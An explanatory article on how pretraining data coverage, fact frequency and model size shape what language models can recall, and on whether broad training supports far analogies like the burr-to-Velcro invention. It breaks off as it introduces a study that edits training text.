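# Pretraining Data Coverage, Breadth of Knowledge and Cross-Domain Analogy in Large Language Models

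## What pretraining data, domain knowledge and analogy mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that often contains trillions of words and word fragments. Most of what the model can later state without looking anything up comes from that corpus, which covers some fields in detail and others hardly at all.

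Inventors and scientists have often solved a problem in one field with an idea from another. A language model trained on text about botany, textile engineering and thousands of other subjects should be well placed to do the same. Its success depends on what it learned from that text and on whether it applies the right knowledge to a problem that doesn't mention it.

### Tokens, parameters and next-token training

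A model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a separate program called the tokenizer. The tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary that gives each common English word a single token. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of how models handle rare information, explains that rare names, and words from languages with little text online, break into several tokens. For example, "hooks" is probably one token, while "burdock" may well be two.

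Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, write this as P(w_i | w_<i), the probability of token w_i given all the tokens before it. Take the sentence "Burdock burrs cling to fur with tiny hooks." Before training, the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary more or less at random when it reaches the last word. The corpus supplies the right answer, and a simple formula scores the prediction:

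loss = −log P(correct token)

The loss (with natural logarithms) is about 4.6 if the model gave "hooks" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5. Training then shifts each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers used in its calculations, very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Nobody has to label the documents, because the text itself contains the correct answers.

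A language model can learn facts by learning to predict the next token, as Jurafsky and Martin's examples illustrate. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, and completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about Virginia Woolf. Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the most likely next token is "Charles", and once the model has added that to the text, the most likely next token is "Darwin". The model stores what it learns in its parameters, but many facts share the same parameters, so one cannot look up a single fact there as one would in an encyclopedia.

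### Why most facts are rare

Words occur very unevenly. A few ("the", "a", "I") make up most of any text, while words like "accordion" and "catamaran" hardly ever turn up. If one ranks words from the commonest down, the frequency f of the word at rank r roughly follows a power law:

f(r) ∝ 1 / r^a

For words, the exponent a is close to 1 (Piantadosi, 2014, *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*), so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. Badhe and colleagues describe the information in web-scale text as following roughly the same kind of curve.

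Suppose, then, that a corpus states a million different facts, that a is exactly 1, and that the commonest fact appears a million times.

| Rank of the fact | Times it appears | Share of all mentions, from rank 1 to here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

The thousand most common facts account for just over half of all mentions. The long tail, the 90% of facts that appear ten times or fewer, accounts for about a sixth. A larger exponent makes the drop steeper. If a were 1.2, the thousandth most common fact would appear about 250 times instead of 1,000.

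Piantadosi calls the law a good approximation at best, and shows that the usual way of plotting it makes the fit look better than it is. Researchers usually take a word's rank and its frequency from the same sample, so even equally likely words would produce a falling curve by chance. Facts are harder to count than words because the same fact can be worded in countless ways, so researchers mostly count names instead. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, searched the corpus behind OLMo-2, a family of models whose training data is public. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million, a ratio of about 65 to one, even though Luxembourg is a well-known country. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to pretraining data, groups Wikipedia's people, places and things by how often other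 pages link to them. The middling and rare groups together make up 99.7 per cent of the total.

A name count also flatters coverage. Most mentions of Luxembourg, in addresses or football results, presumably teach nothing about its steel industry.

Badhe and colleagues point out that a fact's expected effect on the parameters during training is proportional to how often it occurs. Later updates from more common text can overwrite a rare fact. The model can also do fairly well on a rare fact by guessing something typical. For example, "thorns" is a reasonable guess for how a prickly plant holds on to a passing animal, but it is wrong for burdock.

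The same survey counts specialised fields as part of the long tail, including know-how that practitioners seldom write down, such as diagnostic routines or craft techniques. A corpus can therefore contain little text about a field even if thousands of people work in it every day.

### Fine-tuning and document lookup

After pretraining, the longest stage of training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. In instruction tuning, the most common kind, these texts are instructions and questions paired with good responses. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, as pretraining does. Its main purpose is to teach the model how to respond, but developers can also use it to add material from a particular field.

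Document lookup doesn't change a model's parameters, also called weights. When a question comes in, a search system finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, the text that the model continues. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting changes only the context and the calculations run on it, not the weights. The model therefore retains nothing from the added text once it leaves the prompt. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, treat a model's "memory" as its training data plus, sometimes, a collection of documents it can query.

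A model can therefore answer a question about burdock correctly by using what it learned in training, which is recall in the strict sense, or by using a botany page in its prompt.

### Three meanings of "knows a field"

The claim that a model knows botany can mean three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Coverage can mean simply that the text was in the pretraining corpus. Anyone can check this claim about the data by searching the corpus if the developer has published it, but the developers of the strongest models generally have not.

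It can mean that the model can recall the field's facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish between facts a model has stored and facts it can recall. They ask the model each question several times and define its grade, g, as the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. The model *encodes* a fact if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one prompt that closely resembles the original source, such as the passage itself cut off just before the answer. The model *knows* the fact only if g exceeds 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. If the source says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and a reverse one is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

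The definitions use "at least one" for stored facts and "every" for usable ones because a single success under favourable conditions shows that the model has stored the fact, whereas a model with usable knowledge should still answer correctly when the wording changes. If a model fails even when given the original passage, the problem is in what it stored, and a bigger model or more text may help. If it succeeds there but fails on the plain question, it has stored the fact but cannot reliably retrieve it, which calls for a different remedy.

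The third meaning is that the model can use the knowledge on a problem it has not seen before. Neither of Calderon and colleagues' definitions covers this, and they do not claim otherwise. A model might answer every question about burdock correctly, in both directions, and still suggest only a slightly improved zip when asked for a better fastener. However, reverse recall is close to what an inventor needs, because the inventor starts from a function (gripping and letting go) and has to get to the plant.

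### Analogy, near and far

An analogy matches two situations by the relations within each. The familiar situation is the base, often called the source, and the one with the problem to solve is the target. The mapping lists which part of the base corresponds to which part of the target. In the standard example, the solar system is the base and the atom is the target. The planet maps to the electron and the sun to the nucleus because the planet orbits the sun as the electron orbits the nucleus. Their size and material don't matter. This emphasis on relations over appearance comes from structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983.

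Analogies range by degree from near to far. In a near analogy, the base and target belong to similar fields and their parts tend to resemble one another, as when a tailor borrows the hook-and-eye from a dress to close a coat. In a far analogy, the two fields share relations but little vocabulary or appearance, as with a weed and a coat.

People find far analogies harder, largely because they have trouble thinking of the base at all. Petersen and colleagues note that surface resemblance steers what people retrieve from memory, even though people prefer relational matches once they see them. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, add that people who have framed a problem in a familiar way keep reusing their own field's solutions, and that nobody knows enough fields to search them all. Broad pretraining should give a model knowledge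 of more fields, but it is much less clear that it stops the model from searching only one.

### The burr in four steps

The hook-and-loop fastener, which most people call Velcro after the brand, is a far analogy from botany to clothing, and it divides into four steps:

1. Know the base.
2. Know the target.
3. Find the link between them.
4. Check that the link holds.

Each step can fail while the others succeed, and the failures may look alike because any of them can end without a working fastener. The sections below take the steps in order. The first sections, on corpus contents, recall and mixing ratios (the share of training text that each field gets), cover knowledge of the base and the target. The next, on combining facts, mapping and unprompted discovery, cover the link, and the cases from engineering and science show what the check involves.

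The burr is the base of the analogy that led to Velcro. According to the company Velcro, the Swiss engineer George de Mestral came home from a hunting trip in 1941 with burdock burrs on his trousers and his Irish pointer. He put one under a microscope and saw thousands of tiny hooks, which had caught in the loops of the fabric and in the dog's fur. *February 9, 1990* (2004), an article in the American Physical Society's APS News, dates the trip to 1948 and names cockleburs instead, but also describes the hooks. Many people already knew that burrs stick, and de Mestral saw how. A model trained on a corpus full of gardeners' complaints about burrs could learn that they are a nuisance without learning how they stick.

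Swissinfo's *How a Swiss invention hooked the world* describes the problem that is the target of the analogy. Zips frequently jammed, and de Mestral wanted an equally simple way to bind two materials and part them again. Understanding the target also required knowing what looms and fibres can do. De Mestral had trained as an electrical engineer and learned much of this from a weaver in Lyon. Text covers this sort of craft knowledge badly, and a model without it might propose hooks that no loom can make.

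Linking the burr to the fastener means matching the burr's hooks to the hooks on one strip of tape, the loops in the fur to the loops on another, and the tug that frees the burr to the pull that opens the fastener. De Mestral was lucky to start from the base of the analogy, the burr stuck to his trousers. Someone who starts from a jammed zip has to search everything they know for something that shares no words with zips, and can fail even if they know every necessary fact. The wording of the eventual patent would not have helped. Inventors Digest's *Velcro still has holding power* gives the title of the American patent, granted in September 1955, as "Velvet Type Fabric and Method of Producing Same". Document lookup is a weak remedy at this step, because a person with a zip problem has no reason to search for "burdock".

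De Mestral's idea for a hook-and-loop fastener took nearly twenty years to reach mass production. According to APS News, the hooks and loops in early attempts were the wrong sizes for each other. Nylon, which keeps its shape, replaced cotton. The hooks had to be firm enough to hold but flexible enough to let go. The weavers made each hook by cutting a loop, so the angle of the cut had to be exact. De Mestral solved that with a cutter modelled on barbers' clippers, a second analogy from a much closer source.

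Checking an analogy also means asking which features of the base should not carry over. The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *How Did a Walk in the Woods Lead to the Invention* (2024) explains that burrs spread the plant's seeds by attaching to whatever passes. A cuff has to close every morning for years, whereas a burr can do its job by catching once. An unwanted trait also carried over, as Swissinfo notes that the strips tend to fill up with hair, dust and fur after a few months of use.

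## What web, book and encyclopedia corpora contain, field by field

To design a fastener by analogy with a burr, a model needs text about both plants and looms. How much of each its training data contains depends on choices that developers make mostly for other reasons, such as removing spam. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is the fullest public record of those choices. It covers a family of models and their training corpus, Dolma 3, which anyone can download.

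### From web crawl to training corpus

Most corpora begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit foundation collects. Its crawling program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The January 2026 crawl holds 2.30 billion pages, according to Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre that keeps a copy. The Olmo 3 team combined 104 such crawls, the last from December 2024.

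Software then extracts the text from each page and discards the menus, layout code and pictures. If a page has a microscope photograph of a burr's hooks, the corpus includes only the words around the photograph.

The Olmo 3 team next applied rule-based filters to drop pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were very short, very long, repetitive or full of symbols, and pages that a language detector did not recognise as English. It then deleted exact duplicates, followed by near-duplicates, such as the same article on several sites with different headers. Finally, it cut long passages that recurred across documents, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

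| Stage in the making of Dolma 3 | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The model was trained on about one document in eighty. Most of the discarded documents were duplicates or junk, but developers disagree about how much to remove. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which documents a large English web corpus, reports that its developers removed duplicates only within each crawl because their test models performed better than when they removed duplicates across all crawls. A page that stayed online for ten years can therefore appear in the corpus many times.

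Rules can't distinguish a clear explanation from a muddled one, so developers usually add a quality filter, a small classifier that scores every page. The Olmo 3 team trained theirs using chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms as good examples. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The filter therefore measures how closely a page resembles a helpful answer, and a terse loom manual would probably score badly. The team then favoured high-scoring pages within each topic and repeated the best of them up to seven times.

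Hugging Face left such classifiers out of FineWeb because they tend to remove text in some dialects more than others. It also built a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, with a classifier that selects text for its educational value. FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a report on another web corpus.

Last, developers add text from outside the general web crawl. This is what went into Dolma 3:

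| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

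The model read the code about three times over and the mathematics pages more than four times.

Two of the team's decisions matter for small technical fields. The team considered a source for pretraining only if it had enough tokens to make a difference at that scale, and kept valuable smaller sources for a short later stage. A complete library of textile engineering would probably have been too small. The team also dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which must have excluded some engineering data sheets.

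### How large the open corpora are

*The Pile* (2021) describes the best-known early open corpus, 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources. Common Crawl supplied only 18% of it. The corpus's makers decided how often a model should read each source. They set two passes for the background sections of American patents, which brought those to 3.65% of the total. These sections describe the problem an invention is meant to solve, so they are useful reading for an inventor. Dolma 3 has no separate patent source.

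Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues count 340 billion tokens in The Pile in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Their own corpus, FineWeb, had 15 trillion tokens at its release and has grown to 18.5 trillion with later crawls. Dolma 3 contains 9.31 trillion tokens, and the Olmo 3 team trained on 5.93 trillion of them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a pool of 16.35 trillion tokens, expanded to 23.05 trillion by repeating sources, and a training run that used about 20 trillion.

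Comparisons between these totals are rough because tokenizers split text differently. *SwaFlow* (2026) puts the Dolma 3 mix at 6.35 trillion tokens, 7% more than the mix's makers did, partly because the SwaFlow team skipped a clean-up step.

Nearly all this growth came from the web. General web text makes up between 76.9% (Dolma 3) and 92.6% (Marin) of recent open mixtures, according to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). Readers could get some idea of the Pile's subjects from its list of sources, but they can't tell what subjects a web corpus covers from the name "Common Crawl".

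### Twenty-four topics and twenty-four formats

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a tool called WebOrganizer to sort a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic (what a page is about) and by format (what kind of page it is). A recipe, for example, has the topic Food & Dining and the format Tutorial. The two labels are nearly independent, so both are useful.

The researchers drew up the categories after looking at existing web directories, Google's advertising categories, Wikipedia's classification and the most common web addresses. They used a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, to sort sample pages, reviewed its answers, and merged or redefined categories where those answers were uncertain. The final set has 24 topics and 24 formats.

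Running a model of that size over the whole corpus would have been far too expensive, so the researchers had it label 100,000 pages and had a smaller model label a million. They then trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate the labels, starting with the smaller model's and finishing with the larger model's. On test pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the classifier's overall accuracy because they exclude the pages where the large model was less confident, which were 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format.

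Each page gets only its most prominent topic. The pieces of the Velcro analogy are spread over four topics. Botany belongs to Science & Technology, gardening (where most complaints about burrs presumably turn up) to Home & Hobbies, textile manufacture to Industrial, and pages about coats to Fashion & Beauty.

The first column of figures below gives each topic's share of the corpus after rule-based filtering and deduplication. The next two give its share after a quality filter from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, the web corpus whose method the Olmo 3 team followed. The last gives its share in the mixture the researchers chose to raise test scores.

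| Topic | Corpus (%) | After FineWeb-Edu filter (%) | After DCLM filter (%) | Reweighted for tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Finance & Business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
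| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Social Life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 | 25.5 |
| Food & Dining | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Travel | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Crime & Law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Transportation | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Software | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Art & Design | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
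| Fashion & Beauty | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Software Development | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Hardware | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Industrial | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Before quality filtering, web text is mostly leisure, news and commerce. Entertainment, politics, finance and sport make up 31% of it. By format, personal blogs account for 22.9% and product pages for 11.5%, while academic writing makes up 2.7% and technical documentation 0.6%.

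The FineWeb-Edu filter nearly quadruples the share of science and history, more than doubles that of health, and cuts that of entertainment to a fifth. It also raises the share of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. The DCLM filter changes the mix of topics much less. Choosing a quality filter therefore also means choosing a balance of subjects, perhaps unintentionally. To test how much this matters, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's balance of topics and formats but chose pages at random within it. This recovered 84% of the filter's average gain on tests for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% for DCLM.

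To find a better balance, they also trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicted test performance from the mixture, and searched for the best mixture. They aimed at two tests: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on the chosen mixtures and scored them on nine tests.

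| Training text | Average of nine tests (%) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus as it stood | 51.6 | 30.3 | 57.5 |
| Topics reweighted | 53.7 | 31.4 | 56.2 |
| Formats reweighted | 53.4 | 31.7 | 60.9 |
| Topics and formats reweighted | 54.6 | 32.7 | 60.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, then both reweighted | 56.2 | 34.2 | 62.5 |

Reweighting topics alone raised scores by 2.1 points on average, mostly through gains on school science questions. It lowered the score on HellaSwag, one of the two tests it was meant to improve. HellaSwag benefits from text about home and hobbies, while the other test, MMLU, benefits from science text. The gains are real but small. The models were also small, and their MMLU scores were low, given that random guessing scores 25%. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and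 may not carry over to larger models.

### Science and health against engineering and industry

The chosen mixture multiplied science text by six and cut industrial text almost in half. This is unsurprising because MMLU has only one engineering subject, electrical engineering. Developers who tune a mixture to tests like these will tend to reduce manufacturing text, regardless of how useful it is to inventors.

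*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Dolma 3's mixing method, gives token counts for a 5-trillion-token DCLM corpus and for the academic PDFs, sorted by the same topics. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Topic | Web tokens | Share of web | PDF tokens | Share of PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 427 billion | 8.5% | 424 billion | 43% |
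| Health | 393 billion | 7.9% | 108 billion | 11% |
| Industrial | 44 billion | 0.9% | 29 billion | 2.9% |

The filtered web contains about ten times as much science as industry. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus before quality filtering, the ratio was only 2.4 to one, so most of the gap comes from the filter. Industry is better represented in the PDFs, which contain a fifth as much text as the web corpus but two thirds as much industrial text.

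WebOrganizer's categories don't allow a clean comparison between science and engineering, because Science & Technology includes engineering along with physics, biology and mathematics. Industrial covers manufacturing, mining, agriculture, utilities and construction. There is therefore more engineering text than the Industrial row shows, but we can't tell how much more from these labels. Botany and mechanical engineering also share one label, though they are the two fields that an inventor borrowing from plants most needs to tell apart. Wettig and colleagues suggest splitting the Science & Technology category as future work.

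A small share can still be a lot of text. Forty-four billion tokens of industrial web pages is about twelve times the length of English Wikipedia. How much a model learns from these pages depends partly on how often they repeat each fact, and many of them are probably advertising.

### English Wikipedia as a fraction of the whole

Wikipedia is the source most people have in mind when they picture a model's education, and it is tiny. The copy in Dolma 3, which combines the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and Wikibooks as of March 2023, has 3.69 billion tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, FineWeb's original size, k copies of it would make up

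share = k × 3.69 billion / 15 trillion

One copy comes to 0.025%, or one token in about 4,000. Repetition raises the share in proportion if the total stays at 15 trillion and the extra copies displace other text:

| Copies of Wikipedia | Share of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025% |
| 4 | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.17% |
| 41 | 1.0% |

Developers would not train on the same text 41 times. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes did almost no harm, and the Olmo 3 team capped any one source at roughly four to seven passes.

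The size of one copy is uncertain. Chen and colleagues list Wikipedia at 10.07 billion tokens, nearly three times the Olmo 3 figure, though both groups credit the same earlier corpus and neither explains the difference. Even with the larger number, one copy makes up less than a thousandth (0.067%).

In practice the Olmo 3 team did not repeat Wikipedia. The mix contains 2.51 billion tokens of it, about two thirds of one copy. The team compensated in the 100-billion-token stage that follows pretraining, where 3 billion tokens (3%) were questions and answers that another model had written from Wikipedia passages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a similar order, with varied text first and then mainly high-quality sources such as Wikipedia. Web pages also repeat many of Wikipedia's facts in other words, and counts of Wikipedia tokens don't include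 those pages.

### What is thin or missing

**Paywalled papers.** The Olmo 3 team's PDF crawler did not bypass paywalls but still found 238 million different documents, so a great deal of research is free to read. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a report on a small model for classifying and searching text, describes a stricter rule that allows only papers openly available for reuse, including just the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large medical archive. Some collections add abstracts, from which a model may learn that somebody measured the grip of a burr but not how. Wettig and colleagues classified 0.9% of general web text as "truncated", a category that includes pages cut short by a paywall or login.

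**Books in copyright.** Neither the Olmo 2 corpus, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists it, nor Dolma 3 has a general book collection. *ModernELECTRA* takes its books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works. In the United States, that generally means books published before 1931, so most of them would not cover later developments such as nylon, which chemists first made in 1935.

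Commercial laboratories have used far more books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a pirated library was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The court record in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week as *Bartz*, showed that Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. Meta won, largely because the writers who sued had not shown that its models harmed the market for their work.

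At roughly 100,000 tokens each, seven million books would come to 700 billion tokens, nearly as many as all the academic PDFs in the Dolma 3 mix. The real figure is lower because Anthropic's collection included duplicates and the company trained on selections from it. Even so, the open corpora are a poor guide to how many modern textbooks the strongest models were trained on.

**Sites that block crawlers.** A website can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should not visit. The Olmo 3 team's PDF crawler obeyed these files. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a single year, such files came to restrict at least 5% of the text in C4, an older web corpus, and at least 28% of the text from C4's most actively maintained and important sources.

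FineWeb's token counts are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it. The September and October 2023 crawl contributed 252 billion tokens and the June 2025 crawl only 152 billion, but several crawls from 2020 were just as small, long before most site owners worried about AI. Old crawls still contain what a site published before it began blocking crawlers, so blocking mainly removes new material. Hugging Face has also removed some sites from FineWeb after a legal demand.

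**Languages other than English.** *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to Hugging Face's FineWeb, reports that about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl were classified as English when FineWeb was built. The Olmo 3 filters discard documents in other languages. Nineteen languages other than English make up 5% of the training mixture for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, an average of about 0.25% each. The German–English model's developers raised German's share to 7.2%.

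Smaller languages have less text. *TabiBERT* (2025), which describes a Turkish language model, reports 169 million tokens for Turkish Wikipedia, less than a twentieth of the English total, and 621 million for its 5,078 Turkish books. If the Lyon weaver who taught de Mestral had a French trade handbook, an English-only filter would have removed it.

**Unwritten know-how.** Counting what is in a corpus can't measure what never entered it, so the evidence here is indirect. Tutorials make up 3.6% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus and product pages more than three times as much, which suggests that the web has more information on what a machine costs than on how to run it. The exact angle at which to cut a nylon loop is the sort of detail that a workshop learns and keeps to itself, so buying books or making deals with publishers won't recover it.

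### What leading laboratories disclose

The developers of the strongest models do not publish their pretraining mixtures. Penedo and colleagues complained in 2024 that even the makers of Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose models anyone could download, had not released their training data, and that very little was known about how they made it. Some newer reports disclose part of the mixture. *Motif 3* (2026) traces about 70% of its model's corpus to named public datasets from NVIDIA, but states that most of the rest was collected in-house and that the list is incomplete.

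Outsiders can still learn something about training data from court records, which have shown what some companies downloaded. Most known training mixtures rely on Common Crawl, so most models probably share its gaps, except where a company has bought or scanned something better.

A model's tokenizer can also reveal the mixture of its training data. Hayase and co-workers, cited by Wettig and colleagues, estimated a private mixture from the tokenizer's rules alone. A common kind of tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pair of pieces that occurs most often in its training text. The published vocabulary preserves the order of the joins, which shows which pairs were more common. A researcher who knows how often the pairs occur in English, German and Python code can work out what blend of the three would produce that order. The method assumes that the developer trained the tokenizer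 on the same blend as the model. It also needs categories whose spelling differs sharply, so it can estimate the share of German or code but would probably fail to separate botany from mechanical engineering.

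## How the frequency of a fact and the size of the model determine recall

A model can be trained on a good description of burdock's hooks and still be unable to repeat it. Recall depends mainly on how often the fact appears in the training text and how many parameters the model has. Researchers have measured both effects well enough to estimate how rare a fact can be before a model of a given size fails to recall it.

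### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran one of the first large tests of the link between a model's training corpus and its answers. They took quiz questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and counted the training documents that mention both the main name in the question and the main name in its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Because the same person, place or thing can appear under several names, they used an entity linker, a program that matches each mention to an entry in a database. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

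A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions and found that a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The number of documents that mention both names is therefore a rough measure, but it is better than the simpler alternatives. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either name alone did not predict accuracy.

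The clearest results came from BLOOM, a family of open models whose largest member has 176 billion parameters. That model answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten pretraining documents supported the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with over 100,000 supporting documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters.

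Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder in general by measuring how well people answered Natural Questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents in the pretraining data, whereas the models did worst on those questions.

To test whether frequency causes recall, they then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that supported any of them, and trained a second model on what was left. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many supporting documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first had answered those badly as well. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which would have made it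 slightly worse at everything, but that can't explain why the loss was concentrated on the common facts.

The researchers estimated that a corpus five times larger would raise accuracy only slightly. More varied text would not help much either, because facts that were rare in one corpus tended to be rare in the others. Across five corpora, including The Pile and Wikipedia, the rank correlations between document counts were 0.87 or higher, where 1 means an identical order.

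Accuracy improved with model size, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend to estimate that matching people or a strong specialised system would take 10^18 parameters, although they give 10^15 in their introduction. Even the smaller figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model they measured, so neither is much use as a forecast.

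### Frequency during training and across languages

The BLOOM experiments tested only finished models. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed one model, OLMo-7B, as it learned. This earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI comes with its training corpus and with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The researchers asked each checkpoint about the same 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer.

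Recall in English reached about 80% after 209 billion training tokens and barely improved over the next 1.5 trillion. The link between a fact's frequency and its recall was weak after 41 billion tokens and strong by 125 billion. At the last checkpoint, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93.

That number describes groups of facts, since a single fact is either recalled or not. To see how well frequency predicts whether the model recalls an individual fact, Liu and colleagues looked for the count in each language that best separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong.

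| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled despite falling below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Japanese | 352 | 82% | 212 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

Even with a correlation of 0.93, the frequency threshold misclassifies about one English fact in six. The thresholds are also rough, because searches for "France" and "Paris" return both English and French documents, and the best threshold depends on which facts are in the test.

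The last column shows facts that the model recalled in a language whose text seldom states them. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English text, where the same facts are common. The transfer worked mainly for names and for relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on. It is unlikely to help a model recall how a French weaver cuts a loop, because that isn't a name and English text may not contain it either.

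### Editing the training text

Kandpal's team deleted documents from a whole corpus at once. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller changes at a chosen point in training. They used OLMo 2, whose developers published the order of its training documents, so they could return to a checkpoint, alter the next batch of text and resume training. Apart from some random variation between runs, any difference from the original run came from the altered text.

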